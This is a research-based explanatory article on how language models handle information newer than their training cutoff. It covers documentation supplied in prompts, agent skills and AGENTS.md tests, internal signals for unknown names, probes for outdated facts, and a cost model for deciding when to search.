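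A system with a search tool can still deny recent news if it doesn't search. ChatGPT could already search when it denied Maduro's capture. Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right that same morning, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Two days later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so CJR blames the automated process that decides when to search. Perplexity told WIRED that its own system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and might have put less effort into it as a result.

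A search that finds nothing can make a model more likely to doubt that something is real. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a citation-checking tool, the share of real 2021–2023 papers it flagged rose from 13 to 43 percent. It tended to flag a paper after one lookup found no match, even though no single database lists every paper. The newest papers are at greater risk because some databases take weeks or months to add them.

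Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed this behavior in DeepMind's June 2026 tests. Neither those tests nor *HALLMARK* covered Gemini 4, GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models, so it is unclear how often the newest systems do it. Anthropic still guards against it with the notice about recent events in Claude Opus 5's system prompt.

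## What happens when current documentation is supplied

A model that doesn't know the current rule can still answer correctly if it is given the rule. The model or the program running it has to obtain the documentation, and the model then has to follow the documentation where it contradicts what the model learned in training and apply the new rule correctly.

Each of these steps can fail separately. An assistant helping with Gemini 4 Neon might never open Google's documentation. It might open the documentation but still write `thinking_budget`, or it might switch to thinking levels and then pick MINIMAL, which Neon rejects. The user gets an error in all three cases, but a better search tool would help only in the first.

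### Facts that contradict the model's memory

When the prompt contains one clear statement, models usually accept it over what they remember. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source 94 to 100 percent of the time. Supplied text can also have too much influence. In a 2024 experiment by Sitao Cheng and colleagues, which the paper cites, an unrelated passage placed before a question made six models disregard their learned answers more than 60 percent of the time.

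Documentation for a changed rule is harder for a model to follow than a single statement, partly because software settings and official rules are mostly facts that change regularly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in experiments on older models, supplied text changed a model's answer less readily for such facts than for facts that never change.

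Documentation also mixes the familiar with the new. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced names in factual documents with invented ones and asked models to reason about the altered documents. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose toward half, then partly recovered as it approached 100 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that showed this pattern. A guide to a new version of a library is like the half-replaced document, because most of its contents are familiar but a few important details are new.

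### Changed functions with the documentation in the prompt

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested how well models follow and apply software documentation. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, all from versions released after December 2023, and gave them to 11 models with earlier cutoffs. Of these, 128 modified an existing function, 97 added a new one and 45 retired one in favor of a replacement. The models had to write a short program using the current function.

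Some prompts contained only a short description of the change, while others also included the function's official documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the change at all, and its judgments matched human judgments on 91.4 percent of a sample. The researchers then ran the programs that had adopted the change with the library version that introduced it.

| What the prompt contained | Took up the change | Ran, among those that took it up | Took it up and ran, among all programs |
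|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| Both, plus instructions to reason first and check afterward | about 95% | about 74% | 67% |

The last column comes from adding up the paper's counts. It doesn't equal the product of the other two columns because those columns give the three kinds of change equal weight.

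Documentation helped a lot, but a third of the programs that adopted a change still failed to run. Modified functions were the hardest, and only 58 percent of the programs that adopted them ran, compared with 77 percent for replacements of retired functions. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more with what the model remembers. Many of the replacements were also old enough that the models already knew them. For GPT-4o mini, adding documentation lowered the rate on modified functions from 78 to 70 percent.

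Most of the gain in the table's last row came from the self-check. The model was instructed to reread its program, confirm that it used the current function with the required inputs and no invented ones, and rewrite it if anything was wrong. Ashik and colleagues report that the added instructions produced a gain of 11.33 percent relative to the earlier rate, which is a rise of about 7.5 percentage points in the share of programs that ran.

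Even with the self-check, 195 programs did not reflect the change. In 42 percent of these, the model left out what the documentation required, and in another 16 percent it used only the old function. When one prompt asked GPT-4o mini to use NumPy's new `unique_values` function, the model called the older `np.unique` and named a variable `unique_values`, so someone skimming the code for the new name would find it. When the task involved a newly added function, models that did not use it usually made up a different function.

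Another 781 programs incorporated the change but didn't run. The model gave the function wrong inputs in 27 percent of them and made false assumptions about its behavior in 16 percent. But 48 percent failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors.

That last figure shows how weak these models are by current standards. They were released between 2023 and early 2025, the smallest has 1.3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini did best overall. The kinds of mistakes they made are more informative than the rates, which almost certainly understate how well a 2026 model would use the same documentation.

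### Libraries missing from the training data

Many companies have private code libraries that never appear in public training text. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used `ndonnx` and `numba-cuda` as stand-ins for such libraries, because both were first released in 2024 and the tested models were unlikely to know them. Its 356 tasks needed five to seven functions each on average. In the most favorable condition, the prompt contained the specification of every function the task needed, so the model didn't have to search for them.

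On the `numba-cuda` tasks, supplying documentation raised LLaMA 3.1 70B only from 35.9 to 44.2 percent correct, and DeepSeek-V3 from 30.0 to 39.0 percent. Some gains were larger, such as the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's rise from 23.4 to 52.6 percent on `ndonnx`. Models score above zero without documentation because they can solve some tasks in ordinary Python.

When the prompt included the specifications, the three small models that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely rarely invented functions or broke the stated rules for inputs. Their main error was leaving out functions that the task required, and their programs included only about half of those functions. In one case, the specification of `multiply` required at least one input in the library's own array format. The prompt also described the function that converts inputs to that format, but the model didn't use it and the program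 failed.

Zhang and colleagues found that small models did better after training on practice tasks than when given a library's specifications. Each model wrote thousands of tasks and solutions from the specifications, and the researchers discarded solutions that failed automatic checks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. On `ndonnx`, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 20 percent with no help, 38 percent with the specifications, 48 percent after training and 55 percent with both, but someone has to repeat the training whenever the library changes.

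None of the three automatic methods tested for retrieving relevant documentation found more than 23 percent of the functions a task required. When one of these methods added irrelevant `numba-cuda` pages to the prompt for ordinary Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 85 to 53 percent.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they wrote each program without running it. A current coding agent could run the program, see the error from `multiply` and fix it.

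### Documentation that agents leave unopened

A coding agent can often open the documentation itself, but it has to decide to do so. Developers commonly supply documentation as a skill, a package of instructions and reference material. The agent sees the skill's name and a short description, and it reads the rest only if it judges the skill relevant.

In January 2026, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested supplying current documentation for features of version 16 that were too new for models to have learned. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares an optional skill with an index of the documentation placed in AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents read at the start of every session.

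| Set-up | Project builds | Passes code-style checks | Passes tests | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Optional skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to open it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 56 percent of cases, the agent never opened the optional skill. Adding an instruction to open it raised the opening rate to over 95 percent.

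The test was small. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every percentage in the table fits a set of 19, so agents would have passed five more tasks with the instruction and four more than that with the index. Vercel also has a commercial interest in showing that agents can write good Next.js code. This matters less for the comparison between skills and the index, because the company expected skills to do better.

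Opening the documentation wasn't always enough. Agents told to open the skill still failed about four out of 19 tasks. The order of work also affected the results. An agent told to open the skill first wrote one new feature correctly in the page but missed a required change in the project's configuration file. It got both right when told to explore the project first.

The index that did best is only a list of file names, so the agent still had to open the files. Vercel thinks it works because the agent no longer has to decide whether to look anything up. But the index came with an instruction to prefer the documentation over training data, and Vercel didn't test the two separately.

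Later models open skills more often, though not all of them do so reliably. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that, on tasks that came with relevant skills, GPT-5.5 opened one in 99 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 in 68 percent in Claude Code, and Kimi K2.6 in 58 percent in OpenHands, an open-source agent program. Opus 4.7 solved 64 percent of tasks when it opened a skill and, by calculation, about 55 percent when it didn't. That gap can't measure the benefit of reading skills, because the agent may skip them on tasks it finds easy.

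The more skills a task needs, the more likely an agent is to skip at least one. If a task needs four skills and the agent has a 60 percent chance of opening each one independently, it opens all four only 13 percent of the time. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and describes 20,400 trials designed to measure the real rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The trials vary the skill's name, its description and the wording of the task.

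### The notice in Next.js projects

The Next.js team has since built the approach into the framework. Versions 16.2 and later include a copy of their own documentation. From version 16.3, the development server adds a notice to AGENTS.md when it detects a coding agent. According to the Next.js announcement, the notice begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know", warns that the version may differ from the agent's training data, and directs the agent to the relevant guide before it writes any code.

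With this notice, the agent doesn't have to work out that something has changed. Matching the documentation to the installed version also prevents the opposite mistake of using new features in an older project. The team has retired skills that only contained reference knowledge. According to its Next.js guide for coding agents, it now uses skills for jobs with many steps, such as moving an application to a new caching system.

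The public Next.js test results include more recent agents. The percentages fit a set of 28 tasks.

| Agent | Without AGENTS.md documentation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April 2026) | 43% | 75% |

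The five agents in the top row probably no longer need the documentation because these features aren't new to them. Claude Fable 5.1's training data, for instance, runs to June 2026, months after Vercel's first test. The five agents' perfect scores don't show how they would handle a framework that changed after their training. Where other agents still had gaps, the documentation closed most of them.

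The scores are also inflated, because an agent passes a task if any of four attempts succeeds. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, a similar test for a rival framework, also reports first-try rates. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 97 percent of those tasks overall but 84 percent on the first try. The Sonnet 4.6 scores are instead too low, because tasks added after its run count as failures.

### Google's skill for the Gemini API

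Skills did better in Google's test. Schmid and McDonald wrote a skill that lists the current Gemini models and SDKs, gives short code examples and links to the full documentation. They then reran their 117 prompts, giving each model one tool to open the skill and another to download web pages. According to Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rose from 28.2 percent (33 prompts) to 96.6 percent (113 prompts).

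The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning. That is plausible, since the model has to recognize that the skill applies and then follow it rather than habit. But their test doesn't separate reasoning from other differences between the generations, such as how well each model uses tools. A 2.5 model that never opened the skill would get the same score as one that opened it and ignored it.

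Some prompts that named a Gemini 2.0 model failed even with the skill available. The test checks only which SDK the model chose, so the 96.6 percent result is good evidence that the model followed the documentation, but not that it applied the documentation correctly.

A skill can also go out of date. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update their copies by hand, and that an old copy could eventually do more harm than good. Google also offers a documentation server that coding tools can search live, which avoids this problem if the agent uses it.

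Reviewers can mistake a skill's current information for false claims. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *gemini-api-dev* (2026), a March 2026 security audit of a copy of Google's skill, accused it of "falsely claiming" that older models were outdated and described Gemini 3 as "non-existent", although Gemini 3 had been out for more than three months. The auditor was probably a language model whose training data predated Gemini 3. The audit still rated the skill safe, but a stricter scanner that made the same mistake could block correct documentation before any agent saw it.

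### Which step limits strong models

Strong models seem to have little trouble following documentation once they are given it. In *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions about software projects, first with only the code and then with the documentation as well. On questions written to depend on the documentation, its score rose from 0.873 to 0.953 out of 1, and the three other models also improved. The projects were well-known Python libraries, so the models may have remembered some of the answers.

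*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with models up to GPT-5.5. A description of the function they needed, with its name removed, raised their accuracy at choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the library's version number made no further difference, apparently because the models hadn't learned what changed in each version.

Models are worse at applying a changed rule correctly than at recognizing the change, at least outside software. In Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized nearly every change to a medical guideline but fully applied fewer than four-fifths of them. A coding agent can run its program and fix what breaks, whereas leaving a condition out of medical advice produces no error. Running the program still won't reveal a setting that the service silently ignores, such as `temperature` on the newer Gemini models.

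Even when agents have documentation, they might not check their work against it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 3,033 occasions when coding agents read or wrote documentation in real sessions and did not observe such checks. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes agents that open a useful skill and then follow it mechanically, missing a condition or carrying over an assumption that no longer holds.

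For strong coding agents, though, the main bottleneck appears to be getting the documentation, especially deciding to look for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always chose the current SDK when the skill was available, and several agents that failed Next.js tasks without the documentation passed all of them with it. The evidence comes mostly from companies testing their own products, and nobody has measured all three steps separately for a late-2026 model on something newer than its training data.

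Cipollone and colleagues give a reason to expect this bottleneck to last. An agent may write hundreds of function calls in one file, and it looks something up only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. When the models they tested chose the wrong function, it was often a real one from the same library and version. Code like that can pass automatic checks, so the agent may get no error to prompt it to open the documentation.

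## Signals that could tell a model a subject is new

Documentation helps only if something leads a model to open it. In novelty detection, a model identifies that a question concerns something that appeared or changed after its training cutoff. This requires a signal, which could come from the model's internal calculations, its draft answers or the text in its prompt.

Three earlier examples help compare the signals. Google's Interactions API involves a changed rule, CAISSI is a new name that closely resembles another (CAISI), and the Fairwind Program is a new name with no close match. The table's rough judgments of when each signal would work draw on separate experiments, many of them about other kinds of question.

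| Signal | Changed rule | New name with a relative | New name without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for unknown names | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Low probability for a name | Rarely | Sometimes | Usually, if the model has to produce the name |
| Disagreement among answers | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Version number in a project file | Yes, if it is higher than any the model learned | Yes, on the same condition | Only as evidence that the thing exists |
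| Error message | If the old rule fails visibly | If the borrowed rule fails visibly | If the invented rule fails visibly |
| Terms in supplied text | If the text uses new terms or labels the old rule | If the text connects the two names | Yes |
| Search results | If a dated page describes the change | If a page connects the two names | Yes, once pages about it exist |
| Elapsed time | Yes, as a probability | Weakly | Weakly |

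### Features for known and unknown names

Some of the numbers inside a model track whether it recognizes a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal state into thousands of separate features, most of which are off at any moment. They asked Google's small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they computed

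separation score = share of unknown names that turn it on − share of known names that turn it on

and chose the feature whose worst score across the four types of name was highest, so that it would work for names in general. Reversing the subtraction gave them a matching feature for known names.

The unknown-name feature turned on for "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan", while the known-name feature turned on for *12 Angry Men* and Michael Jordan. For 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-name feature turned on more often and the known-name feature less often, although some of the titles may have been in the training data.

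The researchers tested whether the features affect behavior by artificially increasing them, a technique called steering. Increasing the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the known-name feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering. The model appeared to use these features to determine when to abstain.

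That now seems doubtful. The steering was about twice as large as the internal state it was added to, and Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, showed that this pushes the feature far beyond any value it normally takes. They reproduced the original effect, with abstention on 400 questions about unknown names rising from 33 to 79 percent. But when they set the feature near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points. Copying the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one reproduced about 12 percent of the difference in abstention between the two. Both of these smaller effects could be due to chance.

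A single feature may capture too little of the signal. Che and Li also computed a direction from the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown names. Copying the value along that direction reproduced 89 percent of the difference in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 27 percent in Gemma.

The features can still be useful to a developer who reads them from outside the model. A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Che and Li measured 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature. A monitoring program could use such features to trigger a search, whether or not the model itself uses them.

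Another of their tests is relevant to things that have been renamed. Models were 11 percentage points more accurate when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". The models had evidently stored some facts that they could not retrieve under the unfamiliar name. A model that doesn't recognize "CAISI" may likewise have learned a good deal about the institution, so failing to recognize a name is a better reason to check than to claim to know nothing.

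### The probability of a function's name

A low probability for a token can indicate that a model is guessing when it writes code. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested this signal with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 94 percent of functions that appear more than 100 times, but for 39 percent of those that appear ten times or fewer.

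Their confidence score is the lowest probability among the tokens of the function's name:

confidence = min p(token | the tokens before it)

Suppose a function's name has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.55. The average of 0.83 looks fairly safe, but the minimum of 0.55 shows that the model was unsure about one part of the name. The score leaves out the function's inputs, because a model can be unsure which of several acceptable values to use.

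When the model's confidence fell below 0.8, or the function was missing from an index of real functions, the system retrieved documentation and asked the model to try again. With GPT-4o, the system did this on 3 percent of tasks with common functions and 51 percent of tasks with rare ones. The share of valid calls rose from 66 to 75 percent overall. Retrieving documentation every time lowered it to 51 percent, because the researchers had set their search tool to find the right page only half the time, and the wrong pages misled the model.

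The signal also missed some errors. Without documentation, GPT-4o got 61 percent of the rare functions wrong, but the system looked something up for only 51 percent. So in at least 10 percent of the rare cases, the model made a mistake that triggered no lookup.

Jain and colleagues measured rarity, which is a reasonable stand-in for newness when a function came out shortly before the cutoff. Rarity works poorly for a changed rule, which may concern one of the most common functions in the training data. The model can then write the function's name with a probability near 1 and still get its inputs wrong, and the score would not reflect that error. The index also misses some errors. It would flag `genai.GenerativeModel` in a program that uses Google's new library, where that name no longer exists, but not a `temperature` value that the service ignores or a real function that does the wrong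 job.

Low probability is also a less useful signal when the user supplies the new name, because the model can copy the name from the question with high confidence. If a user asks about the Fairwind Program, any uncertainty would appear in the words the model uses to describe the program, where it is harder to separate from ordinary variation in phrasing.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

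A system can also put the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and computing

H = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give about 2.3, using natural logarithms. If a model has to invent what the Fairwind Program is, it might describe a sailing scheme once and a wind-power subsidy the next time, so the score would be high.

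When a rule has changed, the model repeats the old rule rather than inventing one. It can recommend the old `thinking_budget` setting ten times out of ten and score 0, the same score it would get if that answer were right.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty can identify questions whose answers have changed since its cutoff. It used 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. Across six small models, semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities of the answer's tokens did no better. In 31 percent of the cases where a model named someone who had left the job before its cutoff, it was more confident than in a typical correct answer.

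A model can give consistent answers about a new subject and still be wrong. If it treats CAISSI as a misspelling of CAISI, it will describe the older body each time, with small changes in wording. Asking a second model may not help, since models from different companies often invent the same package names and favor the same old library versions. Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct when they all learned from the same outdated pages.

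### When a familiar name hides a gap

Unknown-name features, low probabilities and disagreement all depend on something being unfamiliar. But a question about a changed rule may contain no unfamiliar words, and a familiar name can make a model less cautious.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, features for "can't answer" seem to be on by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names seem to turn them off. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. When researchers artificially increased the familiar-name features, it named a sport. The increases were large compared with the features' normal values, so this experiment partly shares the weakness that Che and Li found in the earlier steering.

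The model also made a mistake of this kind without any interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, apparently because the model recognized Karpathy's name, although it didn't know the answer. When researchers turned those features down far enough, the model declined to answer. The name "Interactions API" could mislead a model in the same way, because the model may have seen the name many times without having seen the current format.

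Signals of unfamiliarity can also appear when a subject isn't new. The misspelled name "Michael Joordan" activated the same feature as a name the model had never learned. A signal like this can't distinguish a new institution from one that is misspelled, invented, or old but rarely written about. This may be partly why models sometimes "correct" new names to old ones.

A model could avoid some of these problems by considering whether the answer to a question is likely to change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 models could identify questions whose answers change over time, such as which city will host the next Winter Olympics. The best of the 12, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average F1 score of 0.875 across seven languages. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and random guessing would have scored 0.637. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807,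 and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.906. The models' uncertainty about their answers was a much weaker guide to whether an answer would change, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.35.

A model can therefore judge that software settings tend to change even when every word of the question is familiar, but that isn't enough for it to know that its answer is wrong. Pletenev and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly using only the probability that the question's answer was stable. Their predictions on six standard question sets were about as good as chance.

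### A probe for outdated facts

Elbadry and colleagues did find a much better signal inside their models. They trained a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the internal state at the start of the answer, w and b are learned from examples, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each training example had a label showing whether the correct answer at the model's cutoff still held in April 2026. The researchers tested the probe on facts it had not trained on. They also used only questions about years after the model's cutoff year, because otherwise the probe could have relied largely on the year in the question.

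Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. In a larger test with 18 kinds of fact, it averaged 0.82 on a kind left out of training.

This is surprising, because a model's training data can't show that a coach lost a job after training ended. The model might have learned that the job often goes to someone new, that the coach had been there a long time or that a contract was nearly over. Its training data might also contain some text from after the stated cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues don't establish which of these explains the result. The probe worked better for people and organizations that often appear near dates in a public collection of web text, scoring 0.95 for the top quarter and 0.78 for the bottom quarter.

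The researchers also gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff at least 97 percent of the time, so the signal doesn't depend only on the question. However, each model had its own probe, trained with labels for that model's cutoff, so some of the difference could come from the probes.

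The models still gave outdated answers despite having this information. To use it, a developer would need to read it with a probe and connect the result to a search tool, which requires access to the model's internal state and a set of labeled examples. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. Elbadry and colleagues leave software APIs, laws and medical guidelines to future work, so it is unclear whether a probe trained on facts about football coaches would detect a renamed field in the Interactions API.

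### Version numbers and error messages

The prompt can contain plain evidence that a subject is new. Most software projects have a file that lists the libraries they use, often with version numbers. If that file lists version 16 of a framework and the model has learned nothing about any version after 15, the number alone shows that the model's knowledge is out of date, even though the framework's name is familiar.

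To use the version number, the model has to recall the newest version in its training data, and models tend to suggest versions many months older than their cutoff. A model that underestimates how recent its knowledge is would at least check the documentation too often rather than too rarely. The version number didn't help models choose the right function in Cipollone and colleagues' tests, but a model can realize that it should check the documentation without knowing what changed. Next.js makes this easier by putting a notice in its projects that warns the agent directly.

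Version numbers don't cover every change. A company can change an online service without changing any file on the user's computer. Laws and institutions rarely have version numbers, although a standard's edition or a law's year of amendment can serve the same purpose.

An error message is harder to miss, but it comes after the mistake and doesn't always show the cause. If a program fails because Google's old library isn't installed, an agent could reasonably conclude that someone forgot to install it. Installing it clears the error but leaves the program dependent on deprecated software. A deprecation warning is much more useful. In Lin, Liu and Bao's experiment, telling GPT-4o that `pytz` was deprecated was enough to make it stop using the library.

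A model that relies on errors to detect changes will also miss those that never produce one, such as the ignored `temperature` setting or an abolished Vietnamese province on a form.

### Unfamiliar terms and search results

When a rule changes, new terms can appear in material pasted into the prompt, even if the question itself has none. For example, a programmer might paste in a response from the Interactions API with `steps` where the model expects `outputs`. The mismatch is good evidence that the API has changed, provided the model doesn't treat it as the programmer's mistake.

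Labels such as "deprecated" or "legacy" make a change explicit. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tests systems that store facts and retrieve them later. Removing such a label from an earlier version of the test cut the simpler systems' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, which gives some idea of how much labels help. In the final version, old and new statements are identical except for the value that changed, so only the order in which they arrived shows which is current. Old web tutorials often lack such labels too, because few people go back to add them.

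Outdated documents limit what a search can reveal about a setting such as `thinking_budget`. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which such documents made models abandon correct answers. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. The most useful search result for a changed rule is therefore a dated announcement or a migration guide, which gives both the old rule and the new one.

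Even one official page can confirm that something with a new name exists. Finding nothing is much less informative, as Kim and colleagues' test of a citation-checking tool showed.

Search also can't provide the first hint that a subject is new, because the model must already have decided to search. A date can provide that hint before the model writes or looks up anything.

### Estimating the chance of a change from elapsed time

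A model can work out how old its knowledge is by comparing today's date with its training cutoff. Models don't use this information well on their own. They often don't call date tools, and *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) cites research showing that agents misjudge when enough time has passed to justify a fresh tool call. But the calculation is simple, and a program running the model could do it instead.

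Suppose breaking changes to a library arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per year. Divide a period of t years into n short intervals, each with a chance of about rt/n of containing a change. The chance that none of them contains one is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as the intervals get shorter. Therefore

P(at least one change) = 1 − exp(−rt)

If a library averages one breaking change a year, the probability of at least one in the 14 months since the cutoff is 1 − exp(−14/12), or about 69 percent. The rates in the table are illustrative, not measurements of real libraries.

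| Average rate | 5 months | 14 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change in ten years | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| One in two years | 19% | 44% | 63% |
| One a year | 34% | 69% | 86% |
| Three a year | 71% | 97% | over 99% |

The time should run from the model's effective cutoff for the subject, not the published one. If the model's knowledge of the library ended six months before its published cutoff, the 14 months become 20 and the 69 percent rises to 81 percent.

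A change to the library also may not affect the user's question. If one breaking change in ten involves the function the user needs, the relevant rate is 0.1 a year, and the chance over 14 months falls from 69 to 11 percent. For a program that uses ten such functions, each with its own independent changes, the chance that at least one has changed is again 69 percent. A model therefore has more reason to check when it works on a long program than when it answers a short question.

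The rate itself is uncertain. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes it equally likely that a library averages 0.2 or 1.8 breaking changes a year. The average rate is still one a year, but the chance of a change within 14 months is about 54 percent, the average of 21 and 88 percent. Using the average rate in the formula would overstate the risk.

Real changes aren't always independent or evenly spread, either. Companies often release several at once, which leaves longer quiet periods and makes the formula's answer too high. Other changes follow a known schedule, which is a better guide than an average rate. If a tax authority updates its rates every January, a 14-month gap is certain to include an update, but the formula gives only a 69 percent chance.

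Elbadry and colleagues tested this formula on their questions about office holders and owners. For each question, they divided the number of changes before the model's cutoff by the years on record to get a rate, then applied that rate to the time since the cutoff. On questions with at least one earlier change, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71. This was well below the probe's 0.91 on the same questions but better than any measure based on confidence or disagreement, and the formula required no access to the model.

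They also simulated a system that could check only 20 percent of its answers. Choosing answers at random would find 20 percent of the outdated facts. Choosing them with the formula found 49 percent, and with the probe 63 percent. Using uncertainty about the answer's first token found 45 percent, which is surprising because similar measures did poorly in the main test.

The formula failed on the 8 percent of questions with no recorded change before the cutoff, because it gave them all a rate of zero and so no chance of ever changing. A better version could start from the average rate for similar libraries or institutions and adjust it as evidence about the particular one accumulates. The models judged fairly well which answers change over time, so they might be able to supply a rough starting rate themselves, but Pletenev and colleagues asked them only for a yes or no.

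A new name has no history from which to calculate a rate, but the time since the training cutoff can still help a model interpret it. As that time grows, so does the number of real products and institutions the model couldn't have learned about. "CAISSI" would probably be a typing error two weeks after the cutoff, but after two years the model has much better reason to suspect it is real.

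## What a model should do when it suspects a gap

A model that suspects its knowledge is out of date still has to reply. Suppose a packaging engineer asks how tall the warning symbol must be under the third edition of ELS 40, an invented labeling standard for e-bike batteries. The second edition, which the model knows well, set a minimum of 5 mm. The third raised it to 8 mm, but it came out after the model's training cutoff, so the model has learned nothing about it.

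| Response | Sample | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "The symbol must be at least 5 mm high." | Print labels that break the new rule |
| General warning | "The symbol must be at least 5 mm high. My information may be out of date." | Recheck everything, or ignore the warning |
| Labeled analogy | "I don't know the third edition. The second required at least 5 mm, so check whether the symbol height has changed." | Look for one number in the new edition |
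| Abstention | "I don't know what the third edition requires." | Start from nothing, but without a wrong number |
| Lookup | "At least 8 mm, according to section 6 of the third edition. The second edition's minimum was 5 mm." | Use the number, check the source and replace old labels |

The plain answer and the labeled analogy both use the 5 mm figure from the second edition, but only the analogy shows the engineer where the number came from. The analogy works because the model's training data includes a standard closely related to the new one. For Google's Fairwind Program, the closest match in the training data may be access programs in general, and an analogy with those would be little better than a guess. It would be more useful for the model to abstain and refer the user to Google.

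If a lookup fails, for example by finding only pages about the second edition, the model can say so and use the labeled analogy instead.

### When a lookup is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is out of date, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of looking. The model should look the answer up when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes of a programmer's time and a search takes half a minute, the threshold for searching is a 5 percent chance of error (0.5 / 10). These figures are illustrative.

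A 5 percent threshold is easy to reach. If a rule changes on average once in ten years, the elapsed-time calculation puts the chance that it has changed above 5 percent about six months after the model's effective cutoff. The model doesn't need a precise estimate, since 20 percent and 60 percent lead to the same decision. One page of documentation often covers many rules, so a single lookup can be worthwhile for a long program even when no single function in it justifies a search.

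The formula assumes that looking always produces the right answer. Suppose instead that a lookup fixes an outdated answer with probability s and spoils a correct one with probability m. The condition becomes

p × s × L − (1 − p) × m × L > c

The threshold rises to about 8.5 percent with a good search tool (s = 0.8, m = 0.02) and to about 36 percent with a poor one (s = 0.5, m = 0.2). Jain and colleagues' experiment, in which constant retrieval made GPT-4o worse, resembled the case with the poor tool.

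### Without a search tool

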